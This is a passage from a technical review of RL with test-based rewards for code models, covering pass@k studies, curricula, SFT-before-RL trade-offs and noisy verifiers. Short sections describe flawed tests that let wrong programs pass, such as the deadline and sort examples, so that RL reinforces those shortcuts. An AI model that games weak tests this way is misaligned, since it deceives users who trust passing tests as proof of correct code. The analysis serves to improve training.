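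Companies with closed models disclose much less. OpenAI and Anthropic publish benchmark scores for their coding models, but Song and colleagues complain that many leading systems are closed, which hides how developers build the training data and tune the RL stage. Liu and colleagues likewise found no systematic study in frontier models' technical reports of how SFT and RL interact. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the strongest models' coding ability comes from test-based RL, or whether these models would code as well if developers replaced some of that RL with more SFT.

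## Sampling studies: new solutions or more reliable ones

A higher pass@1 after RL can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it solves the same problems in a larger share of its attempts. Most training reports give only pass@1, which can't distinguish between these two effects. Researchers can tell them apart by sampling many programs per problem before and after RL.

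Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. RL makes the model much more reliable on A but almost wipes out its occasional successes on B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 50.5% |

RL has more than doubled pass@1 and halved pass@100. With four or more attempts per problem, the earlier model does better.

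On average, GRPO's update for a problem raises the pass rate on that problem, so most of the damage to B must come from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. B's own updates rarely offset this damage, because most of its groups contain no passing program. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if different problems depend strongly enough on different strategies, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is best for every problem, the model can improve without such losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall on problems like B, which the starting model rarely solves, because the model can settle on a wrong approach before a rollout contains a correct one.

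### Where the starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RL for many public models, typically with 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. Two of the RL models were for code:

- **CodeR1-Zero** has 7 billion parameters. Its developers started from a Qwen2.5 model and ran 832 steps of GRPO on 12,000 contest problems. Yue and colleagues tested it on 279 LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to the original benchmarks.
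- **DeepCoder** has 14 billion parameters and started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues tested it only on LiveCodeBench, because of the cost.

Both starting models had already been through SFT, so the results are direct evidence about what RL adds to it. The RL models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of samples, k, grew. In mathematics, the crossover came when k was in the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues call the code results highly consistent with the mathematics results, but they show the crossover points for code only in graphs.

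The paper also lists which problems each model could solve in one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The starting model solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so four were lost after RL and one was gained. This is weak evidence of a loss, because a split at least this uneven among the five problems that only one model solved would happen by chance more than a third of the time. The one gained problem is also a small exception to the paper's conclusion that the starting model could already produce the solutions found after RL.

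A longer series of measurements in mathematics is more convincing. Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and tested it as training went on, on the 2,000 training problems and on 821 new ones:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
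| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model had a much higher pass@k than its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher, while RL draws on reasoning the model already has. The comparison covers only mathematics, and the teacher was almost a hundred times larger than the student, so it shows what SFT can do with excellent answers to train on.

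### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of attempts, a model can get the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with the RL model that DAPO had trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as k increased. On the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two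 easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which includes many physics problems.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing by reading the reasoning themselves, on school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The starting model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. The RL model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound chain. Guessing therefore matters more on some benchmarks than on others.

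Lucky successes should matter less for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by chance. They remain a problem when the tests are weak. If 1% of a model's attempts are wrong programs that pass the tests, a hundred attempts will include at least one of them 63% of the time.

### Longer training

*AceReason-Nemotron* found the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result on the same benchmark. On LiveCodeBench v6, its 7-billion-parameter RL model scored about 10% higher than the distilled model it started from at every k from 1 to 1,024. With 64 attempts per problem, RL added 30 solvable problems on v5 and 23 on v6. When Liu and colleagues started RL from their stronger SFT model instead, RL still added, on each version, more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

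One explanation is that earlier RL runs were too short or too narrow. But AceReason's developers also removed coding problems that had faulty tests, so training length isn't the only difference from the models Yue and colleagues tested.

The best-known evidence for longer training comes from ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL made progress on letter puzzles that its starting model handled poorly. But longer training doesn't always help. Yue and colleagues' run got worse at large k as training continued. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested ProRL and its starting model on competition mathematics and found that ProRL did worse at large k.

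### Starting from zero

Sun and colleagues built the DELTA coding tasks to test whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it always failed before. Their main test comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model must write a program that accepts the robots whose tape meets a condition, such as containing the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The program can use only two kinds of component. Pullers remove a colour from the front of the tape and send the robot in a direction that depends on that colour, and painters add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these programs, so no model could have learned it in pre-training.

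Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on this family of problems. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of training it on 742 examples:

- GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward learned nothing, since every rollout failed.
- Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
- Switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward worked. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it shot up, and the finished model solved practically all of the 100 test problems.

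A model can have a small chance of success and still score zero on pass@128. The zero here means 12,800 failures in a row, which a model with a success rate of 0.02% would produce about 8% of the time. GRPO training sampled about 346,000 programs during the 450-step plateau, so it had many more chances to find a rare success than the test did. Still, going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding is a bigger change than most people mean by "more reliable".

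*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. If a program needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will write the whole program correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. The complete solution is then new in practice, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

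The recipe did not solve a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed but no program passed them all. Training on easier problems could replace partial credit only when those problems were of a similar kind. Training on pattern matching prepared the model for the sequence problems, but training on equally difficult number comparisons did not.

Sun and colleagues also measured transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six basic types of problem, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two types, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly repeating path. The main experiments did not include an SFT run, so they don't show whether a few hundred correct example programs could have taught the same skills with less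 computation.

### Gains and losses on the same test

Much of the argument over pass@k has relied on curves that seem to cross. Yang points out that this is a weak test, because neighbouring points on a curve reuse the same samples. To count a crossing as real, Yang required strong statistical evidence that the RL model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public RL models at ordinary length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one met the standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models.

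The limit on answer length can create or hide a crossing between pass@k curves, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. Yang tested ProRL and another RL model, DeepScaleR, on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both models improved pass@1, with no reliable loss at larger k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse than their starting model at every k up to 64. The shorter limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with half of the starting model's.

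Yang then tested four RL models on 1,060 new competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. The results imply these numbers of problems gained and lost:

| Model | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 68% | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 60% | 72% | 11 | 33 |
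| AceReason, 7 billion | 74% | 80% | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 74% | 78% | 21 | 22 |

RL therefore did both. The net loss is statistically reliable for the two smaller models but not for either larger one. Some of the individual gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once per 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time.

Luck can't explain the most extreme cases. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems that the smaller models could no longer solve, RL had made them more consistent in a wrong answer, with the same wrong number making up more than half of their answers to a typical problem.

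*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that the model improved on some problems and got worse on others during training. RL that updated only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts ended with a higher pass@256 than the starting model, while updates on problems the model solved more often could lower it. The hard problems presumably produced some successes later, since GRPO can't learn from failures alone. The results suggest that much of the loss in pass@256 comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

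In circuit design, CodeV-R1's RL stage produced a mild version of the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that pass@10 on VerilogEval-Machine fell from 87.0% to 85.7%, or about two problems, while pass@1 barely changed. This was an exception, since pass@10 rose by 2.0 to 4.6 points on the other benchmarks for which they report it, although more random sampling from the RL model may have contributed to those gains.

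### Solutions from outside, and the value of one good answer

Yang also trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with each method. The SFT copy learned from reference solutions to 1,405 problems, and the GRPO copies practised on 8,000 problems that included those 1,405. On 3,000 new problems, GRPO with eight rollouts per group raised pass@1 by about 23 points and SFT by about 12. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the SFT copy solved 24 more problems than the starting model, and the GRPO copy solved 17 fewer. GRPO also reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while SFT reduced it to 8.6.

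This is the clearest evidence that SFT on outside solutions can widen the range of problems a model solves while RL narrows it. But the runs were short, the model was small, and answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, a limit that Yang's other results give reason to distrust. For code, *LUMOS* (2026) found that SFT and RL scored within about 1.4 points of each other at pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP, and that SFT's lead on HumanEval grew as k increased.

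The advantage comes from the source of the answers, so it shouldn't extend to RFT on the model's own programs. A developer who wants to add a method that the model almost never uses needs human solutions, a stronger teacher, or an RL setup like DELTA's that rewards partial progress towards it. Ordinary RL is better suited to making a method reliable once the model sometimes uses it.

Greater reliability matters a great deal to most users. Someone who asks the invented model for a function and takes the first answer gets working code 22.5% of the time before RL and 47.5% of the time after it. The earlier model's pass@100 of 99.7% doesn't help that person without a way to tell which of the hundred programs work. Reliability also saves computation when good tests are available. At a success rate of 5%, a developer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct program, but at 50%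 only five. The SFT model is the better choice when someone can run hundreds of attempts, has tests strict enough to identify a correct program, and cares most about the problems that RL has made the model stop solving.

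## Experiments that vary the training problems and the starting model

According to the informative-group formula, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. But the formula doesn't show whether training on one problem helps with another, how many different problems a model needs, or how much SFT should come before RL. Researchers have studied these questions by keeping the RL method roughly the same and changing the problems or the starting model.

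### Two stages instead of one

*DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) compared several sets of contest problems for training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The team first used SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 1.27 million prompts. They then tried a smaller set of 470,000 prompts, made by repeatedly training a model on part of the data and keeping only the prompts it got wrong in the next part. With the hard prompts counted twice, the model trained on the smaller set scored within about two points of the one trained on the full set on every benchmark, so focusing on hard prompts made little difference to SFT.

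The SFT model solved 31 of 32 recent LeetCode contest problems at least once in ten attempts, as many as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Its pass@1 on these problems was only 58%, so RL could help by making it more reliable. It solved only eight of 33 recent Codeforces problems within ten attempts.

RL then had two stages:

- **Stage 1** used 9,000 contest problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 24,000 tokens. It was meant to make the model's answers more varied and less repetitive.
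- **Stage 2** used the hardest of the 175 problems in LiveCodeBench v6, with 64 rollouts per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. It started with the 72 hardest problems, then narrowed to 50 and finally to 25.

The table shows pass@1 for the full method and for versions that leave something out. LiveCodeBench v6 isn't a fair test for the runs that trained on it.

| RL training | LiveCodeBench 08–11 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LeetCode | Codeforces |
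|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 60.2 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| All 9,000 problems at once | 67.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| All 175 problems from LiveCodeBench v6 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Stage 1 only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 11.2 |
| Stage 2 only | 63.6 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Both stages | 69.9 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems in stage 2 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 18.8 |

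Training on all 9,000 problems at once, with the longer token limit, produced most of the improvement on LiveCodeBench but none on Codeforces. The two-stage method improved results on both benchmarks, but its lead over the 9,000-problem run on the two recent contests was only about two LeetCode problems and fewer than three Codeforces problems.

The pattern is more believable because it also appeared when Zhu and colleagues applied the same recipe to a much larger in-house model. That model's Codeforces score fell from 15.5% to 12.3% after stage 1 and then rose to 19.4% after stage 2.

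Zhu and colleagues conclude that hard problems provide a useful signal and that easy ones dilute it. The comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because stage 2 also introduced new problems with thorough tests and used eight times as many rollouts per problem. The run on all 175 problems is also weak evidence against easy problems. The model scored lower on its training problems at the end of that run than at the start, so the training had broken down. The run also used fewer rollouts and a shorter token limit than stage 2.

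### Why hard problems need more rollouts

A group of 64 rollouts is far more likely than a group of eight to include one of the model's rare successes on a hard problem. Eight groups of eight would produce as many correct programs on average, for the same compute. But standard GRPO gives the only passing program in a group an advantage of +2.65 if the group has eight rollouts and +7.94 if it has 64, so a lone success has three times the weight in the update when all 64 rollouts are in one group.

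Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rollouts while training on a single hard problem, and the model learned faster with more rollouts. They could run this comparison on only one problem, so it doesn't show how much the 64 rollouts contributed to the full method.

More rollouts may not be enough for some problems. In another test, Zhu and colleagues trained on four problems together for 60 steps, with eight rollouts each:

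| Problem | Pass rate at the start | Pass rate after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 37% |
| 2 | 16% | about 80% |
| 3 | 22% | about 80% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a pass rate of 12.5%, about two thirds of groups are informative, so a shortage of informative groups can't explain why the model made no progress on the fourth problem. Perhaps the model's few successes had too little in common for it to learn from them. The model needs informative groups to learn, but the pass rate alone doesn't predict how fast it will learn.

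The first problem also improved more slowly when the model trained on it alone, which suggests that practice on the other three had helped.

### Writing new problems

Real contest problems are limited in number, and their difficulty rarely matches what a particular model needs. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, had a language model write new ones. Their method works as follows:

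1. The software picks a piece of code as inspiration, either 25 to 50 lines from an open-source collection or a solution to a real contest problem.
2. A teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes a function based on it, a description in English and some inputs. The software runs the function on these inputs to get the expected outputs.
3. A student model tries to write the function 32 times from the description and a few of the examples. The student is the same GPT-OSS model, set to reason less.
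4. The teacher sees the pass rate and some of the attempts. It then writes a harder version if the student passed more than 65% of the time, or an easier one if the student never passed.
5. The process runs for six rounds, and the software removes invalid and duplicate problems.

In one case, the teacher wrote a problem about counting the combinations of dice rolls that add up to a given total, and the student passed 87.5% of the time. The teacher then revised the problem to limit the number of dice, and the pass rate fell to 25%. Revising problems this way yielded about four times as many usable problems as writing the same number independently.

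However, a high pass rate can result from a flawed problem rather than an easy one. In another published example, the function has to decide whether a set of tasks can meet their deadlines, given the dependencies between them. The student passed on all eight attempts, some with programs that just added up the running times. The problem's description was missing, and the few test cases didn't expose the shortcut.

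Sancaktar and colleagues used GRPO, without written reasoning, to train Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B Base and Qwen2.5-32B Base. They ran most experiments three times, which few other studies do, but reported the results mainly as curves.

Qwen3-8B stopped improving early when trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and increasing the number to 81,000 made little difference. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones improved all three models' results on LiveCodeBench, even though the amount of training stayed the same and each model saw each problem less often. Qwen3-8B also did better on most measures with this mixture than with the 81,000 real problems, though not on LiveCodeBench's medium problems.

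The synthetic problems seem to have helped by adding variety. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this with three more kinds of task: predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. They compared training on 20,000 function-writing problems with training on 5,000 problems of each of the four kinds. On Qwen3-8B, the mixture gave slightly lower pass@1 on LiveCodeBench but higher pass@10, and better results on mathematics.

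The effect on mathematics depended on the model as well. Adding synthetic function-writing problems to the real ones improved the mathematics scores of Llama and the larger Qwen model, but Qwen3-8B's scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Training on code can therefore improve mathematics scores, but not reliably.

### How hard the problems should be

Sancaktar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 3,036 synthetic problems that differed in difficulty:

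| Training problems | Student's pass rate | Result on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81–91% | Fast early gains, mostly on easy problems |
| Medium | 41–59% | Slightly slower, but as good or better overall, and better on medium and hard problems |
| Hard | 5–16% | Much slower, and lower scores |

This broadly fits the informative-group formula, which favours problems with intermediate pass rates. But the pass rates were measured with GPT-OSS-120B, not with the model being trained, Qwen3-8B Base, which is much weaker. It probably solved the "medium" problems less than half the time at first, so the experiment doesn't show that a 50% pass rate is best.

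Removing easy problems from existing collections also helps. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data Difficulty*, had GPT-4o rate each problem's difficulty and used a small model's actual pass rates to decide where "easy" ended. In a trial on LiveCodeBench, this rule removed 30% of all problems and over 65% of the easy ones. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO on two collections, with and without the easy problems. These are the LiveCodeBench v6 scores:

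| Training problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder | 84.9 | 27.9 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| OlympicCoder, filtered | 81.4 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.1 |
| KodCode | 80.8 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| KodCode, filtered | 81.4 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 |

The filter added 1.7 points in both cases, and the gains came on medium and hard problems. The effect is modest, but the comparison is clean because each pair of runs drew on the same collection.

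Li and colleagues report larger gains from MicroCoder, their own collection of 13,300 problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 after training on it, compared with 35.4 to 37.1 after training on five other sets. MicroCoder's problems are also newer and in a more consistent format, so its lead isn't due to difficulty alone.

Filters based on pass rates can discard most of a collection. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) kept only problems that Qwen3-32B solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts, which left about 3,300 of 11,636. CodeV-R1's filter removed problems that the SFT model always solved but kept some that it never solved.

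A filter applied only once also goes out of date as the model improves. Problems the model never solved at the start may become useful later, and those it solved half the time may become too easy. DRIVE partly addresses this by choosing the hardest remaining problems again in each phase, but it can't bring back problems it has already dropped.

### The order of the problems

Sancaktar and colleagues found that moving from easy to hard problems wasn't the best order for training Qwen3-8B. It led to fast progress and good scores on easy problems, but weaker results on harder ones. Mixing all the levels throughout had a similar drawback, because easy problems dominated the training. Their explanation is that a model's answers become less varied during RL, so time spent on easy problems uses up variety that it will need later.

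Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. But once most of the training problems were easier ones, about halfway through, performance on medium and hard benchmark problems stopped improving and sometimes got worse. It might have been better to stay with medium problems throughout. Starting with the hardest problems made training slower and much less consistent between runs, because early progress depended on a few lucky successes.

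DRIVE did the opposite, training on a broad set of problems and then on the hardest ones, and it did well. Its model had already gone through SFT on hundreds of thousands of worked answers and a first RL stage, and it had 64 rollouts to find a correct solution. Sancaktar and colleagues started from a base model and used eight rollouts. Hard problems may therefore work better late in training than at the start.

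Training on easier versions of a hard problem might also help a model learn to solve it. Sancaktar and colleagues built 1,012 chains of three related problems, one easy, one medium and one hard. In one chain, the task is first to find the angle between two compass bearings, then the smallest sector containing a list of bearings, and then that sector for every point on a map. When training moved from easy to hard, the model solved more of the medium and hard training problems with these chains than with unrelated problems of equal difficulty. The chains gave almost no advantage on the benchmarks.

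### How few problems are enough

Training on a few dozen problems can measurably improve a model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO on 64 hard but solvable Codeforces problems also raised the model's score on unrelated problems. In DRIVE, training on 175 unselected problems made the model worse, so the choice of problems and how the training uses them matter more than the number.

To find out whether more problems help, someone has to vary the number and keep everything else fixed. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, did this for coding agents. Their software removes a working feature from an open-source project, describes what the feature should do, and builds tests from the behaviour of the original code. The agent then has to write the feature again. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on different numbers of these tasks and tested it on 200 others and on DeepSWE, a benchmark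 that shares its name with the model mentioned earlier:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | New CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545 | 21.7 | 44.7 |
| About 8,000, unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |

The first 1,000 tasks produced about 65% of the full gain on both benchmarks. Training on the 8,000 unfiltered tasks gave worse results on both than training on 1,000 filtered ones. The filtering removed faulty tests and leaked solutions as well as tasks that were too easy or too hard, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

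Ye and colleagues conclude that performance improves with the number of tasks, but the difference between 3,000 and 5,545 tasks is doubtful. They used a batch size of 32 with 32 rollouts per task, and compared the runs over 70 steps. If each batch held 32 tasks, a run used about 2,240 tasks, too few to exhaust either of the two larger sets. Both of those runs would have seen a random sample of similar tasks, mostly once each, so the gap between them would be largely chance. The smallest set would have run out after 31 steps, and that run reached its best score on the new CodeMidas tasks at step 30, which suggests that fresh tasks help more than repeated ones.

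Researchers often train agents on few tasks because each attempt takes a lot of compute. Each run in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has 80 steps of 16 tasks, so it uses at most 1,280 different tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RL stage that used about 4,000 tasks and left another 10,000 unused. This stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again.

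Other claims about small sets, such as *VeriReason*'s about 20 examples, have less evidence to support them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* cites Code-R1's 12,000 problems as evidence that a small, clean set can produce significant gains, but a gain from one set doesn't show what gain a larger or smaller one would have produced.

Results from mathematics can't fill this gap. Chaudhry's GRPO run needed only 100 number puzzles, all from one narrow type, but contest programming requires many different algorithms. Small training sets can also lead to memorisation. In Yue and colleagues' long run on 2,000 mathematics problems, pass@1 rose almost twice as much on those problems as on new ones.

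### How much SFT should come first

With too little SFT, a model may never produce a correct program, as happened with the rarer programming languages. Too much SFT can make its rollouts so alike that they all pass or all fail. Both problems reduce the number of informative groups, so an intermediate amount of SFT may work best.

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, looked for this point in a specialised task. They trained Mistral 7B to turn a Singapore building regulation into the outline of a Python program that checks compliance with it, containing the names of the classes and functions but not the code inside them. They ran SFT on 664 examples and started GRPO from checkpoints saved after different numbers of passes through the data.

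Nothing in this experiment runs the code. The reward measures how many of the classes and functions match a reference outline, and the test counts the changes needed to turn one outline into the other. Lower numbers are better:

| Passes of SFT | Changes needed before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| 6 | 33.0 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| 12 | 24.4 | almost no improvement |

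Shi and colleagues found that GRPO worked best after 8 to 10 passes. They explain this with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. After 4 passes, entropy was still very high. After 12 or 14, it fell almost to zero partway through an answer, so the model's rollouts were nearly identical.

However, the benefit of stopping at 10 passes was small. Two more passes of SFT, without any RL, reduced the number of changes from 29.2 to 24.4, close to the 23.0 that GRPO achieved. More SFT would therefore have produced much of GRPO's gain at 10 passes.

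Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, ran a similar experiment with real tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 Python problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from five checkpoints, three times each. They tested the models on 40 HumanEval problems. During GRPO they drew 20 samples per problem, and before and after it they ran a larger test with 128:

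| Passes of SFT | pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 before GRPO (larger test) | pass@10 after GRPO (larger test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

The checkpoint with the most SFT had the best pass@1 before GRPO but the worst results afterwards, so pass@1 was a poor basis for choosing the starting checkpoint.

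Aphale and Liu emphasise the scores during training, where the gap between the first and last checkpoints is 0.325. The gap is only 0.044 in the larger test, where the best result came after 1.9 passes. In that test, GRPO also lowered pass@10 from every starting point, most of all after the longest SFT. But pass@1 for the model with the least SFT rose from 0.15 to around 0.3 during training.

Their explanation is that long SFT leads to uniform groups. In the model with the most SFT, pass@1 fell to 0.02 by step 200. If every problem had that pass rate, 85% of groups of eight would be uniform. This explains why the model couldn't easily recover, but not why its pass rate fell so far. Every advantage in a uniform group is zero, and these runs had no KL penalty, so such groups can't have pushed the model towards worse programs.

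More randomness didn't solve the problem either. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest SFT run with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token. This raised entropy and produced the best pass@1 before GRPO (0.60) but the worst pass@10 during GRPO (0.21). Varied rollouts help only if they include different plausible programs, not just random tokens.

Longer SFT does not hurt every model. Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of the problems before GRPO. GRPO slightly raised pass@10 for every checkpoint, and the checkpoint with the least SFT had the lowest final score.

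A larger project, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, found that more SFT was better. The Olympiad score after RL was 43.0% with one pass of SFT, 47.1% with two and 48.7% with three. RL on 2,847 problems added little to the three-pass model, raising its score from 46.7% to 48.7%.

The number of different answers per problem may explain the contrast. That project had 1.2 million worked answers to about 22,000 problems, or roughly 55 each, so even three passes exposed the model to many ways of solving each problem. Repeating a few thousand examples is more likely to teach a single answer to each problem.

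The right amount of SFT therefore depends on the model and the data, so developers can save several SFT checkpoints and try a short RL run from each. In Aphale and Liu's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints with less SFT were already ahead at the first test, 50 steps into the 400-step run.

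## Experiments that vary the tests

A training problem is useful only if its tests distinguish working programs from broken ones. Rejecting a correct program (a false negative) mostly wastes that program, but if the tests accept wrong programs (false positives), RL makes the model produce more of them.

### How one missing test changes an update

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the tests use the lists `[3, 1, 2]`, `[5, 4]` and `[]`. The program `return sorted(set(nums))` passes all three. But converting a list to a set removes repeated numbers, so for `[2, 1, 2]` the program returns `[1, 2]` instead of `[1, 2, 2]`.

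Suppose the policy writes eight programs. Two are correct, three remove duplicates and three return the list unchanged. These are the GRPO advantages with an all-or-nothing reward:

| Program | Copies | With the three tests | With `[2, 1, 2]` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Removes duplicates | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Returns the list unchanged | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Without the fourth test, the update reinforces the program that removes duplicates. It also reinforces the correct program less than half as strongly.

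Suppose the tests do catch the duplicates, but a tight time limit rejects one of the two correct programs. The other gets +2.65 and the rejected one −0.38, so the update still favours correct sorting overall. If the limit rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. False negatives do more harm when they always reject the same method, because the model then learns to avoid it.

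### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the errors are random. Let $c$ be the share of the policy's programs that are correct. The tests reject a correct program with probability FNR, the false-negative rate, and accept a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The share of programs that earn a reward is then

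$$q = (1-\text{FNR})\,c + \text{FPR}\,(1-c) = \text{FPR} + J\,c, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

GRPO raises $q$, the probability that a program passes the tests. Its gradient is $\nabla q = J\,\nabla c$, where $c$ is the probability that the program is correct and $J$ is 1 minus the rates at which the tests reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore $J$ times the update that perfect tests would give. Tests that reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones have a $J$ of 0.7. The model learns more slowly if $J$ is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems with artificial errors in the test results, and learning reversed where $J$ crossed zero.

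Slower learning still lowers accuracy if training stops on schedule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the scores from these runs at a $J$ of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP, mainly with Qwen3-8B. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every pass and failure in a group, and they redrew the errors each time a problem came up. The average score at two late checkpoints stayed within 1 point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%.

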